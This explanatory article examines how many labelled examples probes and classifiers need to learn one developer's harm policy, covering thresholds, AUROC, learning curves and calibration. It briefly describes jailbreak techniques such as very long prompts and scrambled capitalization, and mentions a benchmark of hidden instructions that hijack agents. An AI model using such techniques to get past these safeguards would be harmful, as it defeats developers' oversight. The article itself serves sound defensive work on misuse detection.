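# How many examples it takes to teach a probe or classifier one developer's harm policy

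## Background: harm policies and the classifiers that enforce them

A harm policy is a developer's written statement of what people may and may not do with its AI model, such as the large language model (LLM) behind ChatGPT or Claude. Developers enforce these policies with classifiers, which are programs that take a piece of text, or something computed from it, and return a label such as "restricted" or "permitted". Building a classifier has traditionally meant collecting thousands of hand-labeled examples. But a modern LLM can often distinguish harmful text from harmless text before anyone trains it on a particular developer's policy, so it may need far fewer examples to learn the details of that policy.

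### Why the model's own refusals are not enough

Developers train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to refuse questions about producing biological or chemical weapons. People get around this training with jailbreaks, which are inputs worded or formatted so that the model answers anyway. Some jailbreaks use a very long prompt and others scramble the capitalization, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Kramár, Engels and colleagues write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that Google DeepMind uses misuse detectors because current training techniques do not make refusals robust enough. With a detector in place, an attacker has to get past both the detector and the model's refusal training at once.

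Security engineers call layering safeguards "defence in depth". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), about its Claude Fable 5 model, lists training the model to decline, classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, and later analysis of misuse patterns.

Classifiers are also easier to revise than the model they guard. Fable 5 launched with a classifier that redirected almost every biology question to a less capable model. Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt benign uses, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Fable 5 itself could then answer a patient's question about lab results.

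### Why each developer has its own rules

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and xAI as of November 2025. All five prohibited illegal activity, incitement to violence and endangering children. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had terms on developing weapons, and DeepSeek and xAI had none on misinformation.

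Even the two longest lists differ. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit real-money gambling, sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content, but contain no general ban on sexually explicit material. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits all sexually explicit content, including erotic chat, but does not mention gambling in its prohibitions for all users.

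Companies' rules can differ without any company misunderstanding harm, because the rules depend on what a developer's models can do, who uses its products and how much inconvenience it will impose on honest users to stop a few dishonest ones. Anthropic blocked nearly all biology at Fable 5's launch because its tests indicated that the model could give a weapon-maker help unavailable elsewhere; a weaker model would not need such a rule. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers separate written policies for products that teenagers use. Both companies also make exceptions for approved customers, so they may allow a request from one user and restrict the same request from another.

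Businesses that build on someone else's model may want their own rules, including some that don't follow from any general idea of harm. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a video-game forum that wants to find posts about cheating.

### Prompted and fine-tuned classifiers

The quickest detector to build is a prompted classifier. The developer writes the policy into an LLM's prompt, perhaps with a few examples, appends the text to check, and takes the verdict from the model's reply. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) get a graded score from the same setup by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to two possible continuations, one calling the text high-stakes and the other low-stakes.

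A developer can then change the policy by editing a document. However, a second LLM must process every conversation, which takes more computation. Kramár and colleagues point out that if this LLM is about as capable as the model it monitors, the cost of running the service could double.

A fine-tuned classifier also starts from an LLM, but the developer changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. McKenzie and colleagues replace the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a choice of next word, with a small layer that outputs a class. They then train the whole model on labelled examples. In the traditional version of this method, the classifier does not receive the policy text, so it must learn the rule from what the restricted examples have in common and how they differ from the permitted ones. When the policy changes, someone has to relabel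 the affected examples and retrain the classifier.

The two methods overlap in practice. OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss-safeguard models to apply whatever policy the prompt contains. A developer who writes a policy for one of these models is using a prompted classifier, even though the model has already had a good deal of training on other policies.

### The linear probe

A linear probe avoids the second LLM by reusing work that the monitored model has already done. An LLM breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector, usually thousands of numbers long, for every token. These vectors are the model's activations. The model uses them to work out the next token and normally discards them afterwards. The probe takes the vector from one layer, or several joined end to end, and turns it into a single score:

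p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant that shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the total z to a number between 0 and 1. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from this formula and applies it at every token, so that a score is available while the model is still writing.

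Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and training produced the weights w = (2, −1) and bias b = −1. Anthropic illustrates its chemical-weapons rules with recipes for mustard, which the rules allow, and mustard gas, which they prohibit. If the request for mustard gas gives h = (2, 0.5), the total is 4 − 0.5 − 1 = 2.5 and the score is about 0.92. If the request for mustard gives h = (0.5, 1.5), the total is 1 − 1.5 − 1 = −1.5 and the score is about 0.18. The points where the total is zero form a straight line, 2h₁ − h₂ = 1, that separates the two requests. With thousands of activations, the boundary is a flat surface in a higher-dimensional space, but the arithmetic is the same.

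To train the probe, the developer collects positive examples, which the policy restricts, and negative examples, which it permits, and labels them 1 and 0. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty of −log p for each positive example and −log(1 − p) for each negative one. This penalty grows steeply when the probe is confidently wrong. The LLM stays frozen, so the probe can use only distinctions that are already present in the activations and that a weighted sum can pick out.

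A conversation has many tokens and so yields many scores, which the designer has to combine, for example by averaging them or taking the highest. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, use a non-linear probe that carries information forward from earlier tokens, though its last step is still a weighted sum and a sigmoid. They plot its score over 19 consecutive tokens of a harmful request. The score starts near zero and climbs, and the alarm goes off at the first token that scores above a set level.

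### Thresholds and error rates

That set level is the decision threshold. If the score is above it, the system blocks the reply or runs another check. Otherwise the conversation continues. Suppose a history student's question about mustard gas in the First World War gives h = (1.5, 1) in the two-number model, which produces a score of about 0.73. A threshold of 0.5 flags this question along with the would-be poisoner's recipe request. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lets the student's question through and still flags the recipe request.

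By contrast, Anthropic deliberately has Fable 5's classifiers also block requests that are probably benign. The company calls this range of requests a "safety margin". Like a low threshold, it blocks more honest users and lets fewer dangerous requests through.

A classifier's true-positive rate is the share of restricted content it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of permitted content it flags. If three restricted texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four permitted texts score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 gives a true-positive rate of two in three and a false-positive rate of one in four. Raising the threshold to 0.85 cuts the false-positive rate to zero, but it also cuts the true-positive rate to one in three.

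Researchers often want a measure that does not depend on the choice of threshold, and most use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The seven texts make twelve pairs of one positive and one negative text. The positive text scores higher in ten of them, which gives an AUROC of about 0.83. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) uses AUROC as its main measure because it does not depend on a threshold and remains reliable when one class is much larger than the other.

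For a detector that screens all traffic, that second property can mislead. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and 100 of them break the rules. A classifier with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% catches 90 of the 100, but it also flags about 10,000 permitted conversations, so more than 99% of its alarms are false. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% still leaves about eleven false alarms for each real one. The problem doesn't show up in AUROC because AUROC gives weight to every threshold, including unusable ones that would flag half of all permitted conversations. Two classifiers with the same AUROC can differ a great deal at strict thresholds, which are the only ones that matter here.

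How strict the threshold must be depends on what happens when the classifier flags an exchange. False alarms soon make the service unusable if a flag blocks the user, as Alfano and colleagues warn, but the developer can tolerate many more if a flag only triggers a closer look. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that relies on this tolerance. A linear probe that takes little compute screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier.

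A false-positive rate means little unless we know what permitted content it was measured on. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, most of which are nowhere near violating any policy. Alfano and colleagues allow 5%, but on benign material that they deliberately chose to be difficult. The two rates come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly.

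### Pretrained and post-trained models

A probe reads a model's activations, so what that model has already learned affects how many examples the probe will need. Developers train an LLM in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a pretrained or "base" model that continues whatever text it is given. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using further examples and feedback to teach it how to follow instructions, how to hold a conversation and which requests to refuse. OpenAI's main reasoning models now learn the company's safety policies directly during this stage.

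So if a probe on a post-trained model learns the developer's policy from twenty examples, the model may have already learned much of that policy during post-training, from examples not counted in the twenty. A base model has not had that training, though its training text will have contained plenty about crime, poison and abuse. Some experiments deliberately separate base models from post-trained ones. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trains probes for harmful requests on base models and then tests them on their post-trained successors.

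### From harm in general to one policy

A model's general harm concept is the ordinary distinction between harmful and harmless content, as the model represents it before any training on a specific policy. The policy line is the boundary that a developer's rules draw. The two can differ even within a single subject. For example, the cybersecurity classifiers that Anthropic runs beside Fable 5 leave ordinary fraud and scams out of scope, but they block penetration testing, the authorised break-ins that security professionals carry out every day. A detector that followed the general harm concept perfectly would misapply this policy by flagging the fraud and allowing the penetration testing.

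Moving the threshold will not fix errors like these. In the two-number model, a new threshold shifts the line without rotating it, so the ranking of texts stays the same. If scams score above penetration tests, no threshold can block the tests and allow the scams. The probe needs different weights, which it learns from labelled examples. If a model already separates harmful from harmless text, how many labelled examples does a classifier need to follow one developer's policy?

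## How a developer's policy differs from harm in general

Measuring how far a developer's policy differs from general harm requires comparing two yes-or-no judgements of the same content. For a piece of content x, let g(x) equal 1 if x counts as harmful under the model's general concept of harm, and 0 otherwise. Let p(x) equal 1 if the developer's policy restricts x, and 0 if it permits x. The policy line is the boundary between permitted and restricted content. The disagreement region is all the content for which g(x) ≠ p(x).

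A developer's policy can permit some harmful content and restrict some harmless content. Fable 5's cybersecurity rules, for example, permit fraud and restrict penetration testing.

A model represents harm in degrees, so g needs a cut-off, and the region it covers depends on how strict that cut-off is. g and p must also apply to the same thing, whether requests or whole exchanges. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compares labels for requests with labels for whole exchanges, using 1,050 pairs of a request and a reply. The labels agreed on only 57% to 63% of pairs, depending on who judged the exchange. Most of the disagreements were over malicious requests that models had answered safely. If g applied to requests and p to exchanges, all of these disagreements would look like differences of policy.

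### A policy on chemical weapons

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), who introduced Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, published an example policy in full. The policy, which they call a constitution, lists restricted and permitted content in ordinary language, and an LLM writes training examples from it. The restricted list covers acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponising any "Schedule 1" chemical, a category in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also covers evading export controls and supplier checks for chemicals on Schedule 1 or Schedule 2.

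The permitted list has three columns. One contains harmless chemistry, such as household cleaners, fireworks and school experiments. Another contains harmless activities unrelated to chemistry, such as making a sandwich. The third contains harmful activities that the classifier should also let through, including counterfeiting, ransomware, assassination plots and school shootings. Sharma and colleagues likewise did not train the classifier to flag someone planning a bank robbery. The model behind the classifier can still refuse to help the robber.

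Several permitted entries share vocabulary with the restricted ones. The policy allows "purification of natural gas", "developing release systems for a computer program", and evading export controls for animals. A classifier therefore can't rely on suspicious words or on harm alone.

The policy also restricts some harmless content. The classifier's instructions are to flag every attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the hidden message contains. A novelist who teaches the model an invented language breaks this rule without endangering anyone.

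A strong general concept of harm may even make a developer's policy harder to learn. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from several versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the one trained from the base model did better than the one trained from the harmless version. They suggest that harmlessness training had taught the model to treat all talk of explosives as harmful, which conflicts with the narrower policy. But a classifier trained from a version that had been further trained to be helpful, even when that meant causing harm, also did worse than the one from the base model, so the cause could be post-training in general.

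### What a perfect harm detector would miss

Suppose a service handles 10,000 exchanges, of which 300 are harmful in the ordinary sense, 40 break the developer's policy, and 36 do both. A perfect detector of general harm flags all 300 harmful exchanges. Its precision, the share of flagged exchanges that break the policy, is 36/300, or 12%. Its recall (the true-positive rate) is 36/40, or 90%.

The disagreement region contains 268 exchanges, of which 264 are harmful ones that the policy permits and 4 are harmless ones that it restricts. The detector is right about the other 97.3% of traffic, and its AUROC is about 0.94 if ties count as half. Both figures look respectable even though seven out of eight of the detector's alarms are false.

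If a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two rules, g and p, only labels from the disagreement region help it choose between them, because both rules predict the same label everywhere else. If 10% of labels are wrong, one label from the region favours the rule it matches by 9 to 1, and three that match the same rule favour it by 729 to 1.

Finding one of these cases by random sampling would take about 37 labels on average, and 58% of random samples of twenty would contain none. Harmless but restricted exchanges occur only once in 2,500.

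Training on the disagreement region alone would be a mistake, however. Everything harmful in it is permitted and everything harmless is restricted, so the classifier or probe could learn to treat harmless content as restricted. The training set also needs some of the 36 exchanges that are both harmful and restricted. For a linear probe, which starts with no useful weights, it should include some easy examples too.

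Developers of guard models, which are LLMs trained to classify content for safety, already choose their data along these lines. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes training on harmful prompts and two sets of harmless ones. One set resembles a particular harmful category in topic or wording and differs only in intent, to prevent false alarms at the edge of that rule. The other consists of everyday requests, to prevent false alarms on normal traffic. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes pairing a harmful text with a question about a category it doesn't belong to and labeling the pair "no". This teaches the model that harmful content can fall outside the rule in question.

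Cases close to the policy line are also easier to mislabel. Sharma and colleagues left automatically generated attacks out of their chemical-weapons training data because the supposedly benign examples were so similar to restricted content that they added noise.

### Four ways to depart from general harm

The simplest way for a developer's policy to differ from harm in general is to cover only one topic. If H is 1 for harmful content and T is 1 for content on the topic, the sum H + T − 1.5 is positive only when both are 1. A linear probe can therefore express the rule if the model already represents harm and the topic. The probe has to learn the topic's boundaries from examples. A bomb works by a chemical reaction, yet the constitution lists "creating a bomb" under harmful non-chemistry. A probe that combined harm with the everyday idea of chemistry would get this case wrong.

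An exemption permits something that a rule would otherwise restrict. If R is 1 for content the rule covers, E is 1 when the exemption applies, and both are otherwise 0, then R − E − 0.5 is positive only for covered content with no exemption. The training examples have to show what counts as evidence for E. According to Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek all prohibit using their services for professional advice, such as medical or legal advice, without appropriate professional input. Suppose a paralegal asks for advice on a client's eviction and a lawyer will check the answer. If the paralegal mentions the lawyer, the classifier has to assess whether the claim is credible. If the paralegal doesn't, the request may be identical to one from a tenant acting alone. No number of examples can teach a classifier to separate identical texts, so the developer would have to supply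 the missing fact, perhaps through an account setting.

A policy can also set a threshold of detail or severity. The model may already represent how specific or serious a text is, and then the examples only need to set the cut-off. The constitution permits "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons". A one-line explanation that nerve agents disrupt signals between nerves and muscles presumably qualifies. A pharmacology student's essay on the same mechanism is much more detailed but may be no more useful to an attacker. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder one. The classifiers may have treated difficulty as a sign of danger. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors.

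If a developer's policy ranks severity in line with the model's general concept of harm, moving the cut-off may be enough to match the policy. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models that label content safe, controversial or unsafe. It reports their F1, which combines precision and recall into a score out of 100. On the prompts in Aegis, a safety dataset with strict labels, the largest model scores 91.4 if controversial content counts as unsafe and 76.0 if it counts as safe. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation dataset, it scores 68.8 if controversial content counts as unsafe and 81.3 if it counts as safe. The choice of how to count controversial content therefore accounts for a large part of the difference between these two policies.

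Finally, a policy can depend on convention, as with the ban on ciphers or a list taken from a treaty schedule. Armies used chlorine as a weapon in the First World War, but it is on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, so the constitution's restricted list, read literally, omits it. The instructions that accompany the classifier cover widespread harm from chemical weapons in general, which would include chlorine. Two careful labellers could therefore give a request about chlorine opposite labels if they followed different texts. A general sense of danger isn't enough to determine which chemicals are on a list, so the examples have to cover its entries unless the model already learned the list in pretraining, in a form that the probe can use.

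A developer might make changes other than these four. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model from Ant Group, creates training data by editing policies. Some of its edits widen a rule, add an exemption or move a boundary. Others change how much evidence or intent a rule requires, or which rule takes priority.

A weighted sum can also fail when a policy combines several rules. Suppose a policy restricts harmful chemistry and persuasive writing about elections, but no other combination of these four features. Let the weights be a for harmful, b for chemistry, c for persuasive and d for elections, and let t be the threshold. Restricting both combinations requires a + b > t and c + d > t, so the four weights must add up to more than 2t. Permitting harmful persuasive writing and discussion of chemistry in elections requires a + c < t and b + d < t, so the same weights must also add up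 to less than 2t, which is impossible. A probe can still succeed if the model's activations already represent one of the combinations directly.

### Building rules from separate detectors

One way to address this is to detect each element separately and write the combination as a logical rule. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to detect 23 elements in a model's activations, including "threaten", "taxation" and "create content". Their rule for phishing requires content creation and at least one of three other elements: an instruction to click or enter something, an instruction to provide something, or personal information. An element counts as present if it appears anywhere in the conversation.

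GAVEL tested nine such rules on Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, using misuse conversations and closely related benign ones. It compared them with a classifier trained on the same model's activations to recognise each misuse category as a whole. The classifier's false-positive rate was 7% on average and 35% for phishing. The rules' rate was close to zero on average and zero for phishing.

The method uses examples to teach a detector the elements that make up a rule. The 23 elements took 300 examples each, or 6,900 in all. A developer can then write a new rule from the same elements without retraining the detector, although Rozenfeld and colleagues also set aside 50 misuse conversations per category to calibrate the thresholds.

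GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the test conversations for the nine categories, which may make the test easier than real use. On UltraChat, a general collection of chatbot dialogues, GAVEL's false-positive rate was 8.8%, much higher than on the benign conversations designed to be difficult. One possible cause is that rules can match unrelated parts of a conversation. The tax-scam rule requires only a threat and taxation, so a chat that includes a villain's threat and a later question about tax returns could trigger it. GAVEL supports "not", which an exemption needs, but none of the nine rules uses it. The experiment is good evidence that developers can express topic restrictions by combining elements, but it doesn't test exemptions.

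### How far published policies differ

Companies agree much more about broad categories of harm than about details. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compares the use policies of Llama 4, Gemma, DeepSeek, Qwen and Stable Diffusion. All five restrict infringement or harm, law-breaking and deceit, but their lists otherwise differ. For example, DeepSeek's adds military use, and Gemma's adds sexually explicit content.

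Company policies differ more when harms are divided into finer categories. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) sorts the risks named in 16 company policies and eight government policies into 314 detailed categories, grouped under 45 broader ones. Only four of the 45 appear in every company's policy. Harassment is one of the four, but no company names more than six of its 11 detailed forms. Davidson and colleagues found that only four of 15 categories were common to all five companies they studied. These counts somewhat overstate the practical differences, since a general ban on illegal activity may cover many things that a policy doesn't name.

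Labelled datasets avoid that problem because they record actual verdicts. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combined 32,460 examples from nine safety datasets under a single set of 15 categories. Three LLMs from different companies labelled each example as safe or unsafe and named any categories it violated. They did not fully agree on 38% of the examples, which then went to human judges.

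Mo and colleagues also tested existing guard models on the new categories. Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B was right about safe versus unsafe 70% of the time, but its average F1 across the categories was only 3.9. Fine-tuning on roughly 20,000 examples raised its accuracy to 88% and its category F1 to 68.8. Part of that gain may come from learning the new category names. But the fine-tuned model's category F1 fell to 28.9 on two datasets left out of training.

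Guard models also do worse on rules that are further from ordinary harm. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tests them on real platforms' published policies. On Instagram's rules, the models' average F1 was 71.5 for hate speech and 27.3 for identity misrepresentation. *Poly-Guard* attributes this gap to developers under-representing some risks when they build the models.

In principle, the policy alone can change the label on a large share of content. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, had people label the same 62 pairs of images under five policies. The share labelled unsafe ranged from 0% to 59%. The policies at both ends are deliberately extreme, and the strictest prohibits a picture of a couple embracing.

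### Is there a general harm concept to depart from?

Comparing a developer's policy with general harm assumes that people share a concept of harm, but they often disagree about what is harmful. When annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, their labels matched the original ones only 72.5% of the time, according to *Paved with True Intents* (2026). Only differences in values count against a shared concept of harm, and *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes these from two other causes of disagreement, mistakes in carrying out the task and ambiguity in the policy.

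For *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts. The raters disagreed most about prompts of middling to high harm. Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in ratings, while the raters' own traits, such as education and politics, explained about 2%, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Li and colleagues deliberately chose contentious prompts, so people probably agree more about ordinary traffic. These results suggest that people largely share an idea of what is harmful but disagree about borderline cases.

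A model might still represent that core as many separate concepts. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B for 55 types of harm, from racial hate to employment scams. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the 55 sets of weights. This is weaker evidence for one general concept than it looks, because every probe used the same ten harmless prompts as its negative examples, and the shared direction could partly reflect whatever sets those prompts apart. After Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations, newly trained probes were also accurate, so a single direction doesn't contain everything the model represents about harm. On new data, the original probes' average accuracy fell from 90% to 65%.

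If a model has several harm concepts, the disagreement region still exists, but its size depends on which concept g stands for. A policy against employment scams might differ greatly from the model's average concept of harm but closely match its concept of employment scams. A probe can start from either, so it could need fewer examples to learn a narrow policy if the model has many separate harm concepts.

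## What counts as a label and how label efficiency is measured

When a paper reports that a probe learned a policy from 80 examples, those examples may be decisions by a trained reviewer or texts that an LLM wrote in a minute. The researchers may also have used several hundred more to decide when to stop training and where to set the threshold. To compare such numbers, we need to know what each experiment counted and how good the resulting classifier had to be.

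### Where labels come from

Human judgements are usually the most expensive labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers decide whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants, at a cost of about 8 cents per comment. Each of the 3,800 training comments got one label, but because workers often disagreed, each of the 1,200 evaluation comments got three or six. The evaluation set therefore took 4,350 judgements, more than the training set, which had about three times as many comments. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, treat this as a trade-off between rating more items and collecting more ratings per item.

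An LLM can judge the same comments for about a tenth of a cent each. Classifiers that Hakimi and colleagues trained on 3,800 verdicts from GPT-5.2 did about as well as classifiers trained on the human labels, or slightly better. However, more labels from the same LLM can't correct its consistent mistakes. Every LLM setup in the study labeled comments about border control hostile more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. The wording of the question also mattered. Crowdworkers confirmed 49% of GPT-5.2's positive verdicts when it answered one overall question, and 61% when it answered separately whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed them negatively.

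A synthetic example needs no separate judge because the developer tells an LLM which class to write. The LLM doesn't always comply, so Sharma and colleagues recommend filtering out refusals and off-topic replies. A developer may therefore have to generate more examples than the final count shows. A large count can also include repeated requests. For *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) built six datasets with up to a million labels each, but two of the six take requests from a third and place them inside jailbreak templates or documents that an AI agent reads.

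A soft label is a score instead of a yes or no. It usually comes from knowledge distillation. *Training Machine Learning Models More Efficiently with Dataset Distillation* (Nguyen and Lee, 2021) describes this as passing on the predictions of a large "teacher" model. If the teacher scores one restricted text 0.6 and another 0.99, the smaller classifier can learn which is closer to the policy line. Two hard labels of 1 would hide the difference. But the teacher also needed training labels, and a count of the smaller classifier's examples leaves those out.

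Developers can also use ordinary traffic without reading it, by labeling every conversation as permitted. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) assumes that harmful inputs make up a negligible fraction of real traffic. This assumption is usually safe for training. If one conversation in 10,000 breaks the policy, 100,000 unread conversations contain about ten wrong labels. Those errors matter more for measuring false alarms. A classifier that flags 0.1% of the same conversations flags 100 of them, and up to ten may be real violations. Ordinary traffic also contains few cases near the policy line, so thousands of these examples may teach a classifier very little about where the line is.

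The label count should be the number of independent cases, wherever the labels come from. The probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* score every token, but Cunningham and colleagues give each exchange a single label, so an exchange of a thousand tokens is still one example. A harmful exchange and a harmless one can open with identical text, so the same tokens can appear under both labels.

### Costs outside the count

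Someone has to write the policy before anyone can label by it, and a first draft may not work. Hakimi and colleagues began with a single overall question, but the workers' agreement in a pilot study was only 0.175, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they split the question in two. Their cost comparison leaves out this design work because the human and LLM labels relied on the same guidelines.

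A prompt for generating examples can contain knowledge that would otherwise have to come from labels. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Some of the prompts used to generate these conversations described the kinds of conversation later used to test the probes. A developer who has not yet seen any traffic could not write such a prompt.

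Early stopping uses further labels. A classifier trained for too many passes over the same examples begins to fit chance features of its training set, so researchers hold back a separate labelled set and stop when performance on it no longer improves. Checkervarty used 290 held-out conversations for the harmful-reply probes and 1,908 for the high-stakes probes. A harmful-reply probe trained on 80 synthetic examples thus depended on 370 labelled conversations. The 290 did not adjust the probe's weights directly, so they influenced it less than training examples would have, but they came from the same sources as the test data. The held-out set can also be synthetic, as it was when Checkervarty trained probes on real conversations.

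The developer also needs labelled examples to set the decision threshold. For a strict false-positive rate, these can far outnumber the training examples.

### The learning-curve formula

A learning curve plots performance against the number of training examples, n. Checkervarty fits each curve with this formula:

A(n) = L + (U − L)/(1 + (n/m)^(−k))

A(n) is the classifier's AUROC after n examples. L is the AUROC at the start of the curve, which should be about 0.5 for an untrained probe but may be much higher for a prompted classifier that already has the policy text. U, called the level, is the AUROC the curve approaches as examples accumulate, so U − L is the total gain.

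The half-gain size, m, is the number of examples needed to reach half of that gain. When n = m, the term (n/m)^(−k) equals 1, so the formula gives L + (U − L)/2. The exponent k is the steepness, and a larger k concentrates more of the improvement in a narrow range of n around m.

If L = 0.5, U = 0.9, m = 22 and k = 1, the AUROC reaches 0.7 at 22 examples and 0.86 at 200.

Half of the gain is rarely enough for a developer, but the formula also gives the number of examples for any other share. The share that has arrived by n is 1/(1 + (n/m)^(−k)). For 90% of the gain:

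1/(1 + (n/m)^(−k)) = 0.9

(n/m)^(−k) = 1/9

n = m·9^(1/k)

With k = 1, reaching 90% of the gain takes nine times the half-gain size, and reaching 99% takes 99 times. Checkervarty's median half-gain size for harmful replies was 22, so 90% would take about 200 examples and 99% about 2,200.

The number of examples needed depends heavily on the steepness, k. If k = 2, reaching 90% of the gain takes three times the half-gain size, or 66 examples for a half-gain size of 22. Wu and Wei fit the same kind of curve and find a steepness of 0.61 for one type of probe on Qwen2.5 models. At that steepness, reaching 90% of the gain would take about 37 times the half-gain size, or roughly 800 examples. A developer therefore needs both the half-gain size and the steepness to estimate how many examples to collect.

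### Level and speed

A classifier can learn quickly and still end up worse than a slower one. For example, two curves might both start at an AUROC of 0.5 with k = 1, one with a half-gain size of 10 and a level of 0.90, the other with a half-gain size of 100 and a level of 0.98. After 20 examples, the fast learner's AUROC is 0.77 and the slow learner's is 0.58. The curves cross at 440 examples, and by 1,000 the slow learner leads 0.94 to 0.90.

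Wu and Wei measured such a crossing on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with probes that told true statements from false ones. With fewer than about 9,100 labels, a probe that read one layer at the last token did better than one that read every layer at every token. With more labels, the larger probe did better. It has many more weights to fit, almost thirty times as many on the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, but it can use information that a single token at a single layer lacks.

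A useless classifier can also have a small half-gain size. A curve that rises from 0.70 to 0.72 within ten examples is fast only because the total gain is so small. Checkervarty treats curves with a fitted gain below 0.02 as flat and assigns them no half-gain size. This applied to 68 of 492 curves, 49 of which came from instruction-following data that left the probe at chance.

The half-gain size can also be hard to estimate. If a curve is still rising at the largest training set, the available points may fit either a slow rise to a high level or a fast rise to a lower one. On a third of Checkervarty's non-flat curves, the 95% interval for the half-gain size spanned more than a factor of ten. The smallest training set had ten examples, so when the reported half-gain size is 10, the true value may be lower.

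### Checking can cost more than fitting

Suppose a classifier raises no false alarms on n permitted conversations. If its true false-positive rate is q and the conversations are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − q)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

For small q, the left side is close to e^(−qn), so qn ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3 and q ≈ 3/n. If a probe raises no false alarms on 100 permitted conversations, its true false-alarm rate could still be 3%. Supporting a claim that the rate is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 permitted conversations with no false alarms, fifteen times the 200 examples that might have been enough to train the probe.

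Even 3,000 is optimistic, because it assumes the classifier raises no false alarms. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05%, well below the target, would get through 3,000 permitted conversations without a false alarm only 22% of the time. If it raises one, the developer needs about 4,700 conversations to support the same claim.

Recall is calculated the same way, but from restricted examples. If a classifier catches all 100 restricted conversations in a test, its miss rate is at most about 3/100 with 95% confidence, so its recall is at least about 97%. If it catches 90 of them, its true recall could be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. A hundred restricted conversations can therefore show that a classifier works, but they can't reliably distinguish a good classifier from a slightly better one. They are also harder to find than permitted conversations. If one conversation in 10,000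 violates the policy, a random sample would need a million conversations to yield a hundred violations.

Setting a threshold with a guarantee runs into the same arithmetic. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum number of independent permitted cases as

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

where α is the false-positive rate that the developer will accept and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With δ = 5%, a false-positive rate of 5% requires 59 cases and a rate of 0.1% again requires about 3,000. One of Gao's tests, on agents that operate business software, had only 23 permitted cases for this purpose. That was too few even for a rate of 10%, so Gao set no threshold, although the probe's AUROC was 0.87.

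These guarantees hold only if the calibration cases resemble later traffic. Gao also tested monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which hidden instructions are meant to hijack an AI agent. Thresholds set to allow a 10% false-alarm rate produced a rate of about 19% to 20% on the test cases. A developer needs a second set of labelled cases to detect a mismatch like this.

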